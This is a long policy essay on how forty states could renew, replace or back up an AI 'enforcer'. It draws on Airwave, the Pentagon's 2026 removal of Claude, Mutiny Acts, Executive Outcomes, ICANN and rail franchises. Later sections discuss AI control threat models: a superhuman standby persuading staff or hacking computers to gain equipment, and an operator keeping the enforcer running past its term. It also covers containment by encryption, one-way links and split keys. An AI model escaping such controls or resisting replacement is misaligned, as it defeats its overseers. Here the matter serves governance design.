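More than 300,000 people in the police, fire, ambulance and other services use the Airwave network to talk to each other securely. No other network in Great Britain could do the job. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned it in 2000. Three consortia formed to bid, but only British Telecommunications made an offer, so even the first competition was weak. According to the Court of Appeal's *Airwave Solutions Limited & Ors v Competition and Markets Authority & Anor* (2025), the contract was to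 last up to 19 years, and the tender gave bidders no reason to expect an extension. By the end of that period, the price should have covered all the builder's costs, including 3,800 transmitters, and given it a reasonable profit.

The Home Office began looking for a successor to Airwave in good time. In December 2015 it gave the mobile operator EE the main contract for the Emergency Services Network (ESN), which would carry more data and run mostly over a commercial mobile network. The Home Office planned to switch over by 2020. The American company Motorola won another part of the ESN work and, in the same month, agreed to buy Airwave's owner. Motorola was now helping to replace a network that would earn it money for longer if the replacement was late. The Home Office could have ended the Airwave contract when the owner changed. Instead, in February 2016, the two sides agreed that Motorola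 would keep Airwave running at a fixed price until the Home Office gave notice.

ESN fell behind schedule. In 2018 the Home Office guaranteed that Airwave would run until at least the end of 2022, and received a discount in return. Talks in 2021 produced no deal for the period after 2022. That December the Home Office used a power in the contract to set a shutdown target of the end of 2026, which kept Airwave running at the 2016 prices. Those prices also applied by default if any negotiation failed, and they suited Motorola very well.

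The Home Office had already complained to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator. In April 2023 the CMA concluded that Motorola had "a virtually unconstrained monopoly position". It estimated that between 2020 and 2029 the company would make about £1.27 billion more than a competitive market would have allowed. Airwave brought in about 7 percent of Motorola's worldwide revenue but 21 percent of its pre-tax profit. The CMA also found that the Home Office knew too little about Motorola's costs to judge whether a price was reasonable.

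The £1.27 billion was a forecast, and Motorola never collected all of it. The CMA explained when the case ended that the figure discounts future profits to their value at the start of 2020. Without discounting, the overcharge was almost £200 million a year. A price cap took effect on 1 August 2023, about three years and seven months after the start of 2020, by which time the excess would have totalled roughly £700 million.

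### Motorola's reply

Motorola argued that the two sides had negotiated freely and that the Home Office knew ESN wasn't ready when it agreed to the terms. Motorola blamed the delay on the Home Office's own project, and calculated that over the whole period from 2000 to 2026, Airwave would earn a lower return than the Home Office had accepted at the start.

Motorola said the Home Office could also have bought the network. The contract let it take over the assets at "fair market value", and the network had changed owners three times without disrupting the service. In Motorola's view, the Home Office never used this option because it wanted only short extensions, and buying a national radio network for a couple of years would make no sense.

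Some of this is persuasive. Motorola was not solely responsible for the lack of a replacement, and the Home Office knew what it was agreeing to when it signed the 2016 agreement. But a free negotiation can still be very one-sided, as it was for the small travel agency that gave up its claims to keep its airline contract. The argument about the whole period is weaker. The CMA answered that customers had already paid for the transmitters by 2019 and should not pay for them twice.

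The option to buy is harder to judge. The CMA decided that the Home Office could not credibly use it or even threaten to. Price is probably one difficulty, because a buyer who pays market value for a network that earns monopoly profits may have to pay for those profits in advance.

Motorola's point about short extensions also explains how the Home Office got stuck with Airwave. In 2016 it expected to need the network for about four more years, and in 2018 it was still planning only a few years ahead. Each time, buying the network looked like a poor investment because the Home Office expected ESN to arrive soon. But in 2023 the CMA expected that ESN would probably not be ready until 2029, and possibly later, which would make the extension at least as long as the enforcer's ten-year mandate. If the Home Office had known this in 2016, buying Airwave might have been sensible. The forty states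 could make the same mistake if a successor to their enforcer always seemed to be two years away.

### Better terms without an exit

The Competition Appeal Tribunal dismissed Motorola's challenge to the regulator in December 2023. In January 2025 the Court of Appeal unanimously refused Motorola permission to appeal, which ended the case.

The CMA's *Mobile Radio Network Services Market Investigation Order 2023* caps Airwave's revenue each year until 31 December 2029. Motorola must also report what it invests. If it spends less than a set target on equipment from other suppliers, it keeps 75 percent of the saving, and if it spends more, it bears 75 percent of the extra cost. On 24 November 2026, the CMA began a planned review of whether the cap is still appropriate, according to its *Mobile radio network services*.

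The Home Office still cannot dismiss Motorola, yet it pays almost £200 million a year less than before. So a customer can sometimes get much better terms from an incumbent it cannot replace. But the Home Office relied on the CMA, which could demand information from Motorola and set a price, and British courts could enforce the order. The forty states might do something similar with the company that operates the enforcer, if some government had authority over that company. It would be much harder to impose terms on the enforcer itself, because the states have nothing stronger than the enforcer to make it comply.

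A price cap also doesn't by itself bring the replacement any sooner. Airwave and ESN have to work together during a changeover of at least 27 months, and the connection between them depends on Motorola's cooperation. The CMA warned that Motorola could delay this work or make it more expensive, and that high profits from Airwave gave it less reason to hurry. By cutting those profits, the cap should make delay less attractive, but it can't make Motorola eager to cooperate. An AI enforcer might similarly have to share its sensors and robots with a successor for months before the successor could safely take over.

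### The Pentagon removes Claude

The US Department of Defense had a much quicker way to end its reliance on an incumbent. Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the department's classified networks. Staff used it to turn masses of data into readable intelligence. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent and had no connection to weapons. It was also part of Maven Smart Systems, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting.

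The dispute began when the department demanded the right to use commercial AI models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack without human intervention. In Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the military said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting a critical capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the exceptions covered broad areas of use and gave the company no say in operational decisions.

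The Pentagon's position rested on a fear of hold-up. "America's warfighters will never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Anthropic objected to what the military might do with its models. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) reports that the company thought current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which could endanger American troops and civilians, and feared that mass surveillance would violate citizens' rights.

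On 27 February 2026, a day after Amodei rejected the Pentagon's final offer, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms linked to foreign adversaries. To avoid a lapse while replacing the incumbent, he allowed six months for a handover to another provider. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes his order as saying that Anthropic would continue to provide its services in the meantime.

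### How long would it take to leave?

Many people who worked with Claude expected a long and unpleasant transition. One defence official told Axios (*Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, 2026) that disentangling it would be a "huge pain in the ass". A Reuters report in the Air Force Times quoted an IT contractor who considered Claude the best model available and said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

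A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple. Replacing everything people had built around Claude, such as automated sequences of tasks and agents that searched large datasets, was slower. Staff had also learned which of Claude's answers to double-check. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people rely on machines, worried that staff would keep checking for the mistakes Claude used to make while its replacement made different ones. The forty states' analysts could have the same trouble with a new enforcer, even if it made fewer mistakes overall.

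According to the Air Force Times, some staff were putting off the switch from Claude because they were still using it to build new workflows, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement. Other users went back to doing some tasks by hand in Excel. The people who depend most on an incumbent can therefore resist an order to dismiss it, even if the incumbent does nothing.

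The department had alternatives, however. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks. On 31 August, two more models became available on the department's portal for unclassified work (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). By 10 September, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, according to Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering. He expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

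Reports disagree about when the department stopped using Claude. The BBC reported on 5 October that it had stopped. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, put the delay at about two months, but early October is only about five weeks after the original deadline at the end of August. Michael said in September that all the work on Maven had moved off Claude months earlier. 吳 relates that several sources told the BBC the military used Claude until early October to process intelligence and identify possible targets, including for operations against Iran. Both accounts could be true if the later work took place outside Maven, but it isn't clear from the public reports whether it did.

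Even counting to the later date, the department took a little over seven months to leave its only classified model. It missed Hegseth's deadline but took much less time than the 12 to 18 months that Saunders suggested for certification. The comparison is rough, because Saunders was describing what could happen with one kind of replacement. Still, officials and contractors who thought the department was stuck with Claude were wrong.

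It is less clear how much the department lost by switching. Michael said that staff using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. But Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had good reason to call the move a success. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed features missing from the department's portal, which could not yet build agents or work inside an email inbox, so this comparison isn't a fair test of the models either.

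This dismissal was possible because several companies had already built comparable models for other customers, Claude remained in service while staff moved their work, and people could do some tasks more slowly by hand if something went wrong. The forty states would not automatically have any of these advantages. Their ban would stop other companies from building comparable systems, and if the incumbent left before its successor was working, people could not hold off an invasion by doing its work manually.

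Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, because any supplier might fall behind the others. That reason would have applied even without the dispute. Another senior official told Reuters that losing Claude's coding tool had frustrated developers but they shouldn't rely on a single tool.

### Dismissal for what?

Two courts disagreed about whether the government had treated Anthropic lawfully. On 27 August, District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*). Lin found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

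On 25 September, in a separate case under a different law, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. According to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority considered the label a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal to allow the two uses and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority also took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

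On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the security label was a pretext and that the ruling would threaten every defence contractor (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). On 20 November, Morse considered a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panels that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

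The disagreement matters for an AI enforcer because a body that can dismiss an incumbent for bad work can also dismiss it for refusing a bad order. Suppose 27 of the forty states want the enforcer to monitor their political opponents, and its operator refuses. If another company has a system ready and is willing to comply, those states can let the mandate expire and appoint that company. If they have no replacement, the operator's refusal will probably stand. Supporters of the Pentagon would answer that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide which lawful uses are acceptable. Either way, a replacement gives the renewing body power, and whether that is good depends partly on what the body wants.

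Changing suppliers gave the Pentagon a working model, but it couldn't guarantee a supplier with no conditions. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility and then, after protests from staff and the public, added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had sought.

### England's army, one year at a time

Unlike the Pentagon, England's Parliament usually couldn't leave its incumbent, but it still gained a good deal from regular renewal. In March 1689, soldiers at Ipswich refused to sail for the Netherlands and declared their loyalty to James II, whom William III had just replaced as king. In peacetime, English law gave officers little power to punish soldiers outside the ordinary courts. Parliament therefore passed the first Mutiny Act, which let military courts punish mutiny and desertion with death and was set to expire after about seven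 months. Later Mutiny Acts usually lasted a year, and Parliament kept passing them until 1879.

The Bill of Rights, also from 1689, made it illegal to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Parliament controlled the money too, so a king who wanted a lawful, paid and disciplined army had to keep asking for its approval.

Refusal was rarely attractive. England was at war with France until 1697, and for decades afterwards governments feared that James or his heirs would return with foreign help. In early 1784, Charles James Fox led a majority in the House of Commons that wanted to force out the new prime minister, William Pitt. The Mutiny Act was about to expire, and Fox's side could have blocked the next one. They delayed it, but they weren't prepared to leave the army without discipline, and they let it through as their majority shrank to a single vote.

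Parliament did refuse once, when the danger was lower. After the peace of 1697, members cut an army of more than 80,000 to 7,000 men in England and made William send his Dutch guards home. William was so upset that he drafted a speech announcing he would leave the country. The Mutiny Act expired in 1698, and Parliament didn't pass another for several years, until a new war with France was approaching. The soldiers who remained in service stayed orderly. The same incumbent could therefore be nearly indispensable in one decade and not in the next, because the danger of doing without it had changed.

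In ordinary years, members used the renewal to change the terms. They could argue about where soldiers lodged, what military courts could do and how severely officers could punish their men. Opponents of flogging raised it for decades, and in 1868 they amended the year's bill to end flogging in peacetime. The yearly deadline guaranteed them a debate on a bill the government needed, whereas under a permanent law they would have had to find time for a bill of their own.

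Parliament was in a much better position than the Oregon voters who could only accept or reject a school budget. Its members could rewrite the bill line by line, and if talks failed, the army's officers would lose their authority and perhaps their pay.

The bargaining figures used earlier show how much this second advantage could be worth. If a lapse costs the incumbent nothing, an equal split leaves the states at −450. Now suppose that a lapse would be as bad for the incumbent as for the states, at −1,000 each. Renewal is still worth 100 in total, so the gain from agreeing is

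100 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,100

Each side gets half, or 1,050, so the states end up at −1,000 + 1,050 = 50. They have no replacement and still can't tolerate a lapse, but they are 500 better off because the incumbent can't tolerate one either.

The forty states could try to put the enforcer's operator in this position, for instance by making it post a large deposit that it would lose if the mandate lapsed. This would help with the price and other things the operator controls. It would do little about an honest mistake in the enforcer's judgement, because the operator might not know how to correct it. It could also backfire, because an operator facing ruin would have a strong motive to keep the enforcer running after its term ended.

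An army could in principle have done the same. Oliver Cromwell's soldiers had cleared the House of Commons by force in 1653, so members knew the danger. No army repeated this after 1689, which is encouraging, but the yearly vote was not the only reason. Many officers came from the same landed families as members of Parliament, and some sat in Parliament themselves. An AI enforcer would have no such ties to the body that renews its mandate.

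### Sierra Leone after Executive Outcomes

A government can also dismiss a force it badly needs. In early 1995, rebels of the Revolutionary United Front (RUF) came within about 20 miles of Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone. The army could not stop them, and some soldiers were looting alongside them. The military government hired Executive Outcomes, a South African company of former soldiers that had at most a few hundred people in the country.

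With helicopters and much better planning, the company helped drive the rebels back from Freetown within weeks and retook the main diamond fields that summer. The country was safe enough to hold elections in early 1996, which Ahmad Tejan Kabbah won. The contract cost roughly $35 million over 21 months.

In November 1996 Kabbah signed a peace agreement with the RUF. It required Executive Outcomes to leave five weeks after its replacement, a neutral foreign monitoring group, arrived. That order was sensible, but the monitors never came, partly because the RUF's leader objected to the force the United Nations proposed. The company left anyway at the end of January 1997. The government owed it millions of dollars, foreign lenders wanted spending cuts, and the RUF had made its removal a central demand.

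On 25 May, soldiers broke into Freetown's main prison and freed Major Johnny Paul Koroma, whom the government had jailed over an earlier plot. Kabbah fled to Guinea. Koroma became head of the new junta, which invited the RUF to join it. Kabbah's government had survived about 115 days without the company, which says it had warned him that the government would not last a hundred.

That timing suggests that Executive Outcomes' departure may have caused the coup, and there is some evidence that it did. The company had its own intelligence network and could move armed men quickly by helicopter, so plotters had to take it into account. Soldiers had plotted against Kabbah in 1996, while the company was still there, and failed.

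But Executive Outcomes had not prevented every coup. In January 1996, Julius Maada Bio overthrew Valentine Strasser, the military ruler who had hired the company, and it kept working under Bio. The soldiers who rebelled in 1997 also had their own grievances. The government planned to shrink the army and cut its rice supplies, and it increasingly relied on the Kamajors, a militia of traditional hunters who sometimes clashed with soldiers. Executive Outcomes had worked closely with the Kamajors and helped make them effective, so it had contributed to their rivalry with the army, which became dangerous after the company left.

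Executive Outcomes' departure therefore probably made the coup easier and may have determined when it happened, but it wasn't why the soldiers wanted one. If the company had stayed another year, the plotters might have failed again or waited. The coup also isn't evidence that only Executive Outcomes could have protected Kabbah, since a loyal presidential guard or a few hundred capable peacekeepers might have been enough.

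The lapse still did great harm. A force led by Nigeria restored Kabbah in early 1998, but rebels attacked Freetown again in January 1999 and killed thousands of people. The United Nations later sent more than 17,000 peacekeepers, and the war ended only in 2002. Keeping a small force in place for a few more months would have cost far less, if it had worked.

For the forty states, the most relevant detail is the clause about the monitors. Kabbah's government acted as though a successor that existed only on paper was already in place. The states could let the enforcer leave only once a successor was already doing the job. But anyone able to delay the successor could then keep the incumbent in office, as the long wait for ESN has kept Airwave in use. The states would need some other limit on how long the incumbent could stay.

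### Who was right about being irreplaceable?

Lives depend on emergency radio, so Airwave is indispensable at least until ESN works. Claude was easier to replace than many of its users feared. England had no replacement for its army, but Parliament could manage with a much smaller one in peacetime. Executive Outcomes was nearly indispensable in early 1997, though a modest peacekeeping force might have replaced it.

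People who warned against dismissing an incumbent were sometimes right, but their motives were a poor guide to when. Executive Outcomes had an obvious interest in predicting disaster, and its prediction was roughly correct. The Pentagon's staff and contractors knew Claude well, but many of them overestimated how hard it would be to stop using it. The forty states would be unwise to believe every warning from the incumbent and its users, or to dismiss them all as self-serving. They would need their own evidence about the replacement and about how long they could manage without an enforcer.

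These four cases are not a fair sample, because people write about dependence when it becomes expensive or violent, and a government that quietly changes suppliers leaves few court judgments behind. The cases show what is possible, but we can't use them to estimate how often a renewing body gets trapped.

These cases suggest that it matters a great deal whether rivals exist before the decision. The Home Office had chosen a successor more than four years before it needed one, but the successor was still only a plan, which gave the Home Office little bargaining power. As far as the public knew, the Pentagon had certified no other language model for its classified networks, but several companies had working models, and that was enough to let it leave its supplier in about seven months. If nobody had built a successor to the enforcer, the forty states would be in the Home Office's position, whatever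 the treaty said about succession.

Even without a replacement, the Home Office and Parliament could improve the terms, but only on matters the other side could choose to change. Motorola could charge less, and officers could stop flogging their men. If Airwave had kept losing calls because of a fault that Motorola couldn't repair, a price cap would have made the network cheaper but no more reliable. Similarly, if an enforcer raised false alarms because its judgement was poor, bargaining at renewal wouldn't improve its judgement.

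## Would a standby rival restore the choice?

The forty states could put themselves in the Pentagon's position rather than the Home Office's by paying for a standby rival, a separate enforcer kept ready to take over. Different developers would build it, in the hope that it would not share the incumbent's faults.

### Cold, warm and hot

Engineers classify backup systems by how up to date they are and how fast they can take over. A cold standby is switched off and has no data from after its last update. A warm standby is running and gets regular updates, but needs some preparation before it can take over. A hot standby receives the same live data as the incumbent and can replace it almost at once.

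Suppose the states have to stop the incumbent today, and each day without enforcement costs them 5 on the scale used earlier. The standby is as good as the proven replacement in the earlier examples, which was worth 85 after the switching cost:

| Standby | Latest information | Time to take over | Value of switching today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Live | Minutes | 85 |
| Warm | Yesterday's | 2 days | 75 |
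| Cold | Last year's | 40 days | −115 |

With a hot or warm standby, the states would dismiss an incumbent worth 60. With a cold one, they would keep it.

But renewal votes don't usually require such a hurry. The states vote at the start of the tenth year, so a rejected incumbent still has twelve months to serve. The states could switch on the cold standby the next day and bring it up to date long before the term ended, with no gap in enforcement. They need a hot standby only if the incumbent might fail suddenly, or if they distrust it too much to let it finish its term.

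These figures assume that the standby works. Until someone has tested it thoroughly, it is just another unproven replacement.

### Can a rival improve the incumbent without replacing it?

The economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed a theory of how a potential competitor can restrain a monopolist. Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, defines a contestable market as one that firms can enter on equal terms with the incumbent and leave without losing what they spent to enter. Suppose an airline overcharges on a route no other airline flies. A rival could send a spare plane, undercut the fare, and move the plane elsewhere if the airline cut its own prices. Baumol calls this "hit-and-run entry". In a perfectly contestable market, even a monopolist can't keep excess profits or waste money for long, because either would attract an entrant, and the threat of entry may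 be enough to prevent both.

Baumol offered perfect contestability as a benchmark and warned that real markets rarely, if ever, reach it. The market for AI enforcers would be especially far from it. An airline can use its plane on another route, but a standby enforcer would have only one lawful job. If it never got that job, its builder would lose the whole investment, and the better the threat of replacement worked, the less likely the standby would be to get the job. The states would therefore have to pay for the standby whether or not they ever used it.

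Being able to switch back easily would also help the states. If they could return to the old enforcer within a day, they could try the standby after a fairly minor failure.

The threat of replacement can influence only someone who would mind being replaced. It might persuade the incumbent's operator to investigate false alarms more carefully, but it would not fix poor judgement, so the states would have to be willing to use the standby as well as own it.

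### Emergency operators for internet domains

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, already has standby operators. A company called a registry operator keeps the master list of names in each top-level domain, the last part of a web address, such as .com. If the list became unavailable, websites and email using those names would soon stop working. When ICANN allowed hundreds of new top-level domains, it arranged for emergency operators to take over any that failed.

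Three organisations, based in Canada, China and Britain, hold the five-year standby contracts, according to ICANN's *FAQ About Emergency Back-end Registry Operators (EBERO)*. They would keep domain names working but would not supply extras such as web hosting. Registry operators must deposit their registration data in escrow. They also had to provide between $18,000 and $300,000 per domain to cover the cost of an emergency replacement, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN tests emergency registry with dead dot-brand*.

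In a draft registry agreement, ICANN (2025) sets the threshold for a takeover at four hours of downtime in a week for looking up names, and 24 hours for registering them or checking who owns them. Problems with the escrow deposits can also trigger a takeover.

ICANN has been reluctant to act on these triggers. According to ICANN staff figures that Chan passed on in February 2017 in *GDD Response to EBERO questions*, registries had reached an emergency threshold 27 times, and ICANN had never activated a standby. Many of the domains had no registered names. For the others, ICANN decided that helping the incumbent fix the problem would be less disruptive than replacing it.

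The first takeover came that December, when ICANN (2017) appointed an emergency operator for .wed, which had 39 names. According to the trade news site Domain Incite, its operator had deliberately switched off a required service for a week, hoping that a takeover would keep its customers' names working. In 2023 the operator of .desi asked to hand over its nearly 1,900 names, and ICANN agreed (*DESI to be Placed in the Emergency Back-End Registry Operator Program*, 2023). The following year ICANN (2024) placed .nowruz, which had about a dozen names, in the emergency programme after too much downtime. Yet .gdn, which had about 11,000 names by 2022, repeatedly exceeded the downtime limit between 2018 and 2022, and Domain Incite reported no takeover.

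The emergency operators have therefore mostly rescued tiny domains whose owners had given up or could no longer run them. These rescues are useful, but they are poor evidence that a standby can discipline an incumbent that wants to stay. The forty states might behave much as ICANN did. After each false alarm, helping the incumbent correct its mistake would seem safer to them than starting a second enforcer.

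A temporary replacement can also stay for years. ICANN aims to end an emergency within 12 months. It terminated the .wed operator's contract in October 2020 and said in *Next Steps for the .WED Generic Top-Level Domain* (2021) that it would look for a permanent successor. According to Domain Incite, nothing had come of the plan by July 2024, more than six years after the temporary operator took over. Perhaps the search wasn't urgent because .wed had only 39 names, but an interim enforcer could stay just as long if the states couldn't agree on what should follow it.

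### Britain's operator of last resort

In Britain, a standby rail operator faced a more determined incumbent. In 2009, private companies ran passenger trains in England and Wales under fixed-term franchises. If a company failed, the government was legally required to keep its trains running and could take over as the operator of last resort.

In 2007 National Express agreed to pay the Department for Transport £1.4 billion over seven and a half years to run trains on the East Coast line between London and Scotland. A recession then reduced its fare income. According to the National Audit Office's *The InterCity East Coast Passenger Rail Franchise* (2011), the company warned in February 2009 that it could lose up to £120 million in 2011, and asked for easier terms.

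The department refused. It had a policy of not renegotiating with incumbents, and five other train companies were also in serious difficulty. The auditors estimated that giving those companies similar help would have cost taxpayers between £200 million and £450 million. The two sides then discussed a negotiated exit. The department wanted £200 million and National Express's two other franchises, but the company offered £150 million and wanted to keep the franchises.

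The department had started planning a takeover on 9 June, during these talks. On 1 July National Express announced that it would put no more money into the franchise than its contract required. A new public company took over on 13 November, about five months after planning began, without interrupting the service.

The department kept a very cold standby, made up of written guidance and some shell companies with no business of their own. It could manage with so little because a train company owned hardly any of the railway. Network Rail owned the track, and leasing companies owned the trains. National Express kept the service running until the handover, and later gave up its claim to ticket machines and other investments that it valued at £45 million.

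A standby for an AI enforcer would need to be much more capable than a shell company. But like a shell company, it could take over more easily if the incumbent's operator didn't own the equipment. Motorola, by contrast, owned the Airwave network.

None of the other struggling train companies asked for a negotiated exit. This fits the theory of contestable markets, since one takeover had shown them that the government could manage without them. But they also had other reasons to carry on. National Express lost nearly £120 million on the franchise, including a £31 million bond, and its rivals would not have wanted a similar loss or damage to their reputations.

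MPs thought National Express had escaped too lightly. Margaret Hodge, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, complained that it had paid "just £120m" to leave the contract, according to The Independent's *DfT blamed over failed rail franchise* (2011). *MPs slam DfT over East Coast rail franchise failure* (Johnstone, 2011) reported that the committee put the department's possible loss at up to £410 million. The auditors considered the lost income unavoidable because the recession had reduced fares. The standby kept the trains running but couldn't make the original contract affordable.

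### The danger of a second enforcer

A standby AI strong enough to replace the incumbent would be far more dangerous than the spare train company, because someone could use it to conquer a country. The states would also have to exempt it from their own ban.

Suppose there is one chance in five that the incumbent's value to the states will fall to 60. Switching to a standby worth 85 would then gain them 25, so the standby's expected benefit is 5. If the standby turned on them, the value they receive might fall from 100 to −1,000, a loss of 1,100. On these figures, they should build it only if the chance of that happening is below about one in 220.

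Now suppose the states fear a one-in-twenty chance that the incumbent's value will fall to −900. If it did, a standby would gain them 985, so the expected benefit is about 49, and they could accept a risk of about one in 22. The argument for a standby is much stronger if the states fear a disastrous incumbent than if they fear a mediocre one. It is stronger still if the operator would use the lack of a replacement to demand better terms.

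### Heirs and younger brothers

Kings have had a similar problem with their successors. A named heir has a reason to overthrow the ruler and, as his influence grows, a better chance of doing so. The political scientist John Herz called this the "crown-prince problem". But having no heir is dangerous too. Supporters of an ageing king can't expect his regime to reward them after he dies, so they may prepare for a fight over the throne or start it early. The economist Gordon Tullock argued that inheritance by the eldest son was a good compromise, because everyone knows who comes next and a son is young enough to wait.

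Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted how many monarchs lost the throne to domestic opponents, including through murder and civil war:

| Usual successor | Monarchs | Share deposed | Average age gap between monarch and successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son | 451 | 16% | 22.3 years |
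| Someone the elite elected | 386 | 49% | 15.3 years |
| Next brother | 124 | 57% | 9.6 years |

Perhaps only kings who were already secure could insist on leaving the throne to their sons. To reduce this bias, Kokkonen and Sundell compared different periods within the same states, and the risk of deposition was still about two-thirds lower under inheritance by the eldest son than under election. They concluded that a ruler was safer with no clear successor than with one of a similar age. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, which summarises a later book on 27 monarchies, also links inheritance by the eldest son to fewer civil wars when a ruler was replaced.

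This evidence favours naming the enforcer's successor in advance, so that states have less reason to fight over a vacancy. It also counts against keeping an equally powerful rival beside the incumbent. Youth can make a human successor patient, but AI systems don't age, so the nearest equivalent would be a standby that stays much weaker than the incumbent until the states appoint it.

But the heirs who least threatened a ruler were often the least ready to rule. Election and inheritance by brothers tended to produce adults who could lead an army, while an eldest son might still be a child. Kokkonen and Sundell found that inheritance by the eldest son at first increased the risk that foreign enemies would depose a monarch, and became an advantage only after two or three centuries. The states would face a similar trade-off, because the measures that kept a standby harmless would probably also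 slow its response in an emergency.

More fundamentally, the forty states want to prevent an illegal seizure of power and still be able to dismiss a bad enforcer, but the royal data help only with the first aim. Kings ruled for life, and Kokkonen and Sundell measured how safely they kept their thrones, whether they ruled well or badly.

### Keeping the standby harmless

The most cautious design is to store the standby's parameters, encrypted and disconnected from any network, and not run them, because a system that isn't running can't plot against anyone. Someone could still steal the parameters. To use the standby, the states would have to find enough computers, start it and teach it everything that had happened since its last update, which could take weeks.

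Alternatively, the standby could run continuously without access to robots, weapons or other enforcement equipment. It could follow the same sensor data as the incumbent, so it would know about last night's troop movements. But a superhuman system might persuade its staff to help it, or break into other computers and acquire equipment, so the states would need to send it data over a one-way link and tightly restrict what it could send out. In an emergency, engineers would still have to connect it to the robots, and it would have to start commanding them with little experience.

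The states could also split the key that unlocks the standby. Cryptographers can divide a key into 40 shares so that any 27 are enough to rebuild it and 26 reveal nothing about it. No single state could then start the standby for its own purposes. But collecting 27 shares might take days, and some governments might refuse to provide theirs.

Those refusals could create a new hold-up problem. Any 14 states can end the incumbent's mandate by voting against renewal, and a different 14 could keep the standby locked by withholding their shares. Together, the two groups could cause a lapse that neither wanted. If 14 shares were enough to unlock the standby, blocking it would take 27 refusals, but any 14 states could start a second enforcer whenever they liked.

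Settling the matter before the vote would be better. Each state could leave its share with independent custodians instructed to release all the shares if renewal failed. The default would then be the standby instead of a lapse. This would give the custodians great power, so the states should choose several and require most of them to agree.

For scheduled renewals, the best arrangement is probably to keep the standby in encrypted storage most of the time. The states could update it every year, then run it without enforcement equipment from year nine, so that delegates knew its condition before they voted. This would be too slow if the incumbent failed without warning. For that case, the states would need some other protection for the first few weeks, or they would have to accept the danger of running the standby all the time.

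### Who would look after it?

A standby that is rarely used is an easy target for budget cuts. Domain Incite reported that when ICANN renewed its emergency contracts in 2019, only one domain had ever needed them, and ICANN agreed to pay 30 percent less. Greater competition might explain the lower price, and there is no sign that the service got worse. But in the rail case, the National Audit Office was already worried 16 months after the takeover that staff cuts would make the department lose its "corporate memory" of how to handle a failing operator.

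Neglect would be much worse for an AI enforcer because the systems it has to control keep improving. In the earlier example, where the limit for everyone else rose to 600, a standby left at 100 would be weaker than systems anyone could lawfully own. The states could fix the standby's budget for the whole term as a share of the incumbent's, so that nobody had to defend the spending every year. They could also copy ICANN and require the incumbent's operator to put up money for a replacement in advance.

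The incumbent's operator shouldn't control the standby, for the same reason that Motorola was a poor choice to help replace Airwave. The standby's builder has the opposite conflict of interest. It would profit if the incumbent lost office, so it might exaggerate the incumbent's mistakes or even cause some. A single state that held the standby might be tempted to use it as a weapon. The states should therefore have different bodies build, store and activate the standby.

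ICANN's arrangement separates some of these roles. Under a standby contract from ICANN (2019), the emergency operator takes over only when ICANN declares an emergency and selects it, and ICANN can later order it to transfer the domain to a permanent successor. The states could similarly appoint the standby for two years and bar its builder from competing for the next full mandate. The builder would then have less to gain from undermining the incumbent. But a member of the group that received Chan's email objected that ICANN's system could force a failed domain to move twice in a short time. The states would also face two risky handovers.

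The states would also need another standby as soon as they activated the first, or the replacement would be indispensable from its first day. ICANN has three emergency operators, but three spare enforcers would be expensive and dangerous. The states could store the old enforcer as the next standby if it had been honest but mediocre, but they would have to build another if they had dismissed it because they no longer trusted it.

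## Would sharing the work among several systems help?

A standby system sits idle, so nobody can be sure how well it would enforce the rules until it has to. The forty states could avoid this by running two or more independent systems at the same time, which buyers call dual-sourcing. If they were dissatisfied with one, another would already be doing similar work, with its own equipment and record. The Pentagon followed the same logic when it moved from one language model to several. How much this would help the states depends on how they divide the work.

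### By region, by function, or everything twice

Neyman sketches several alternatives to a single enforcer in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. In one, the United States and China can't agree on a system that both trust, so each builds its own. The Chinese night watchman might oversee America and its allies, while the American one oversees the rest of the world.

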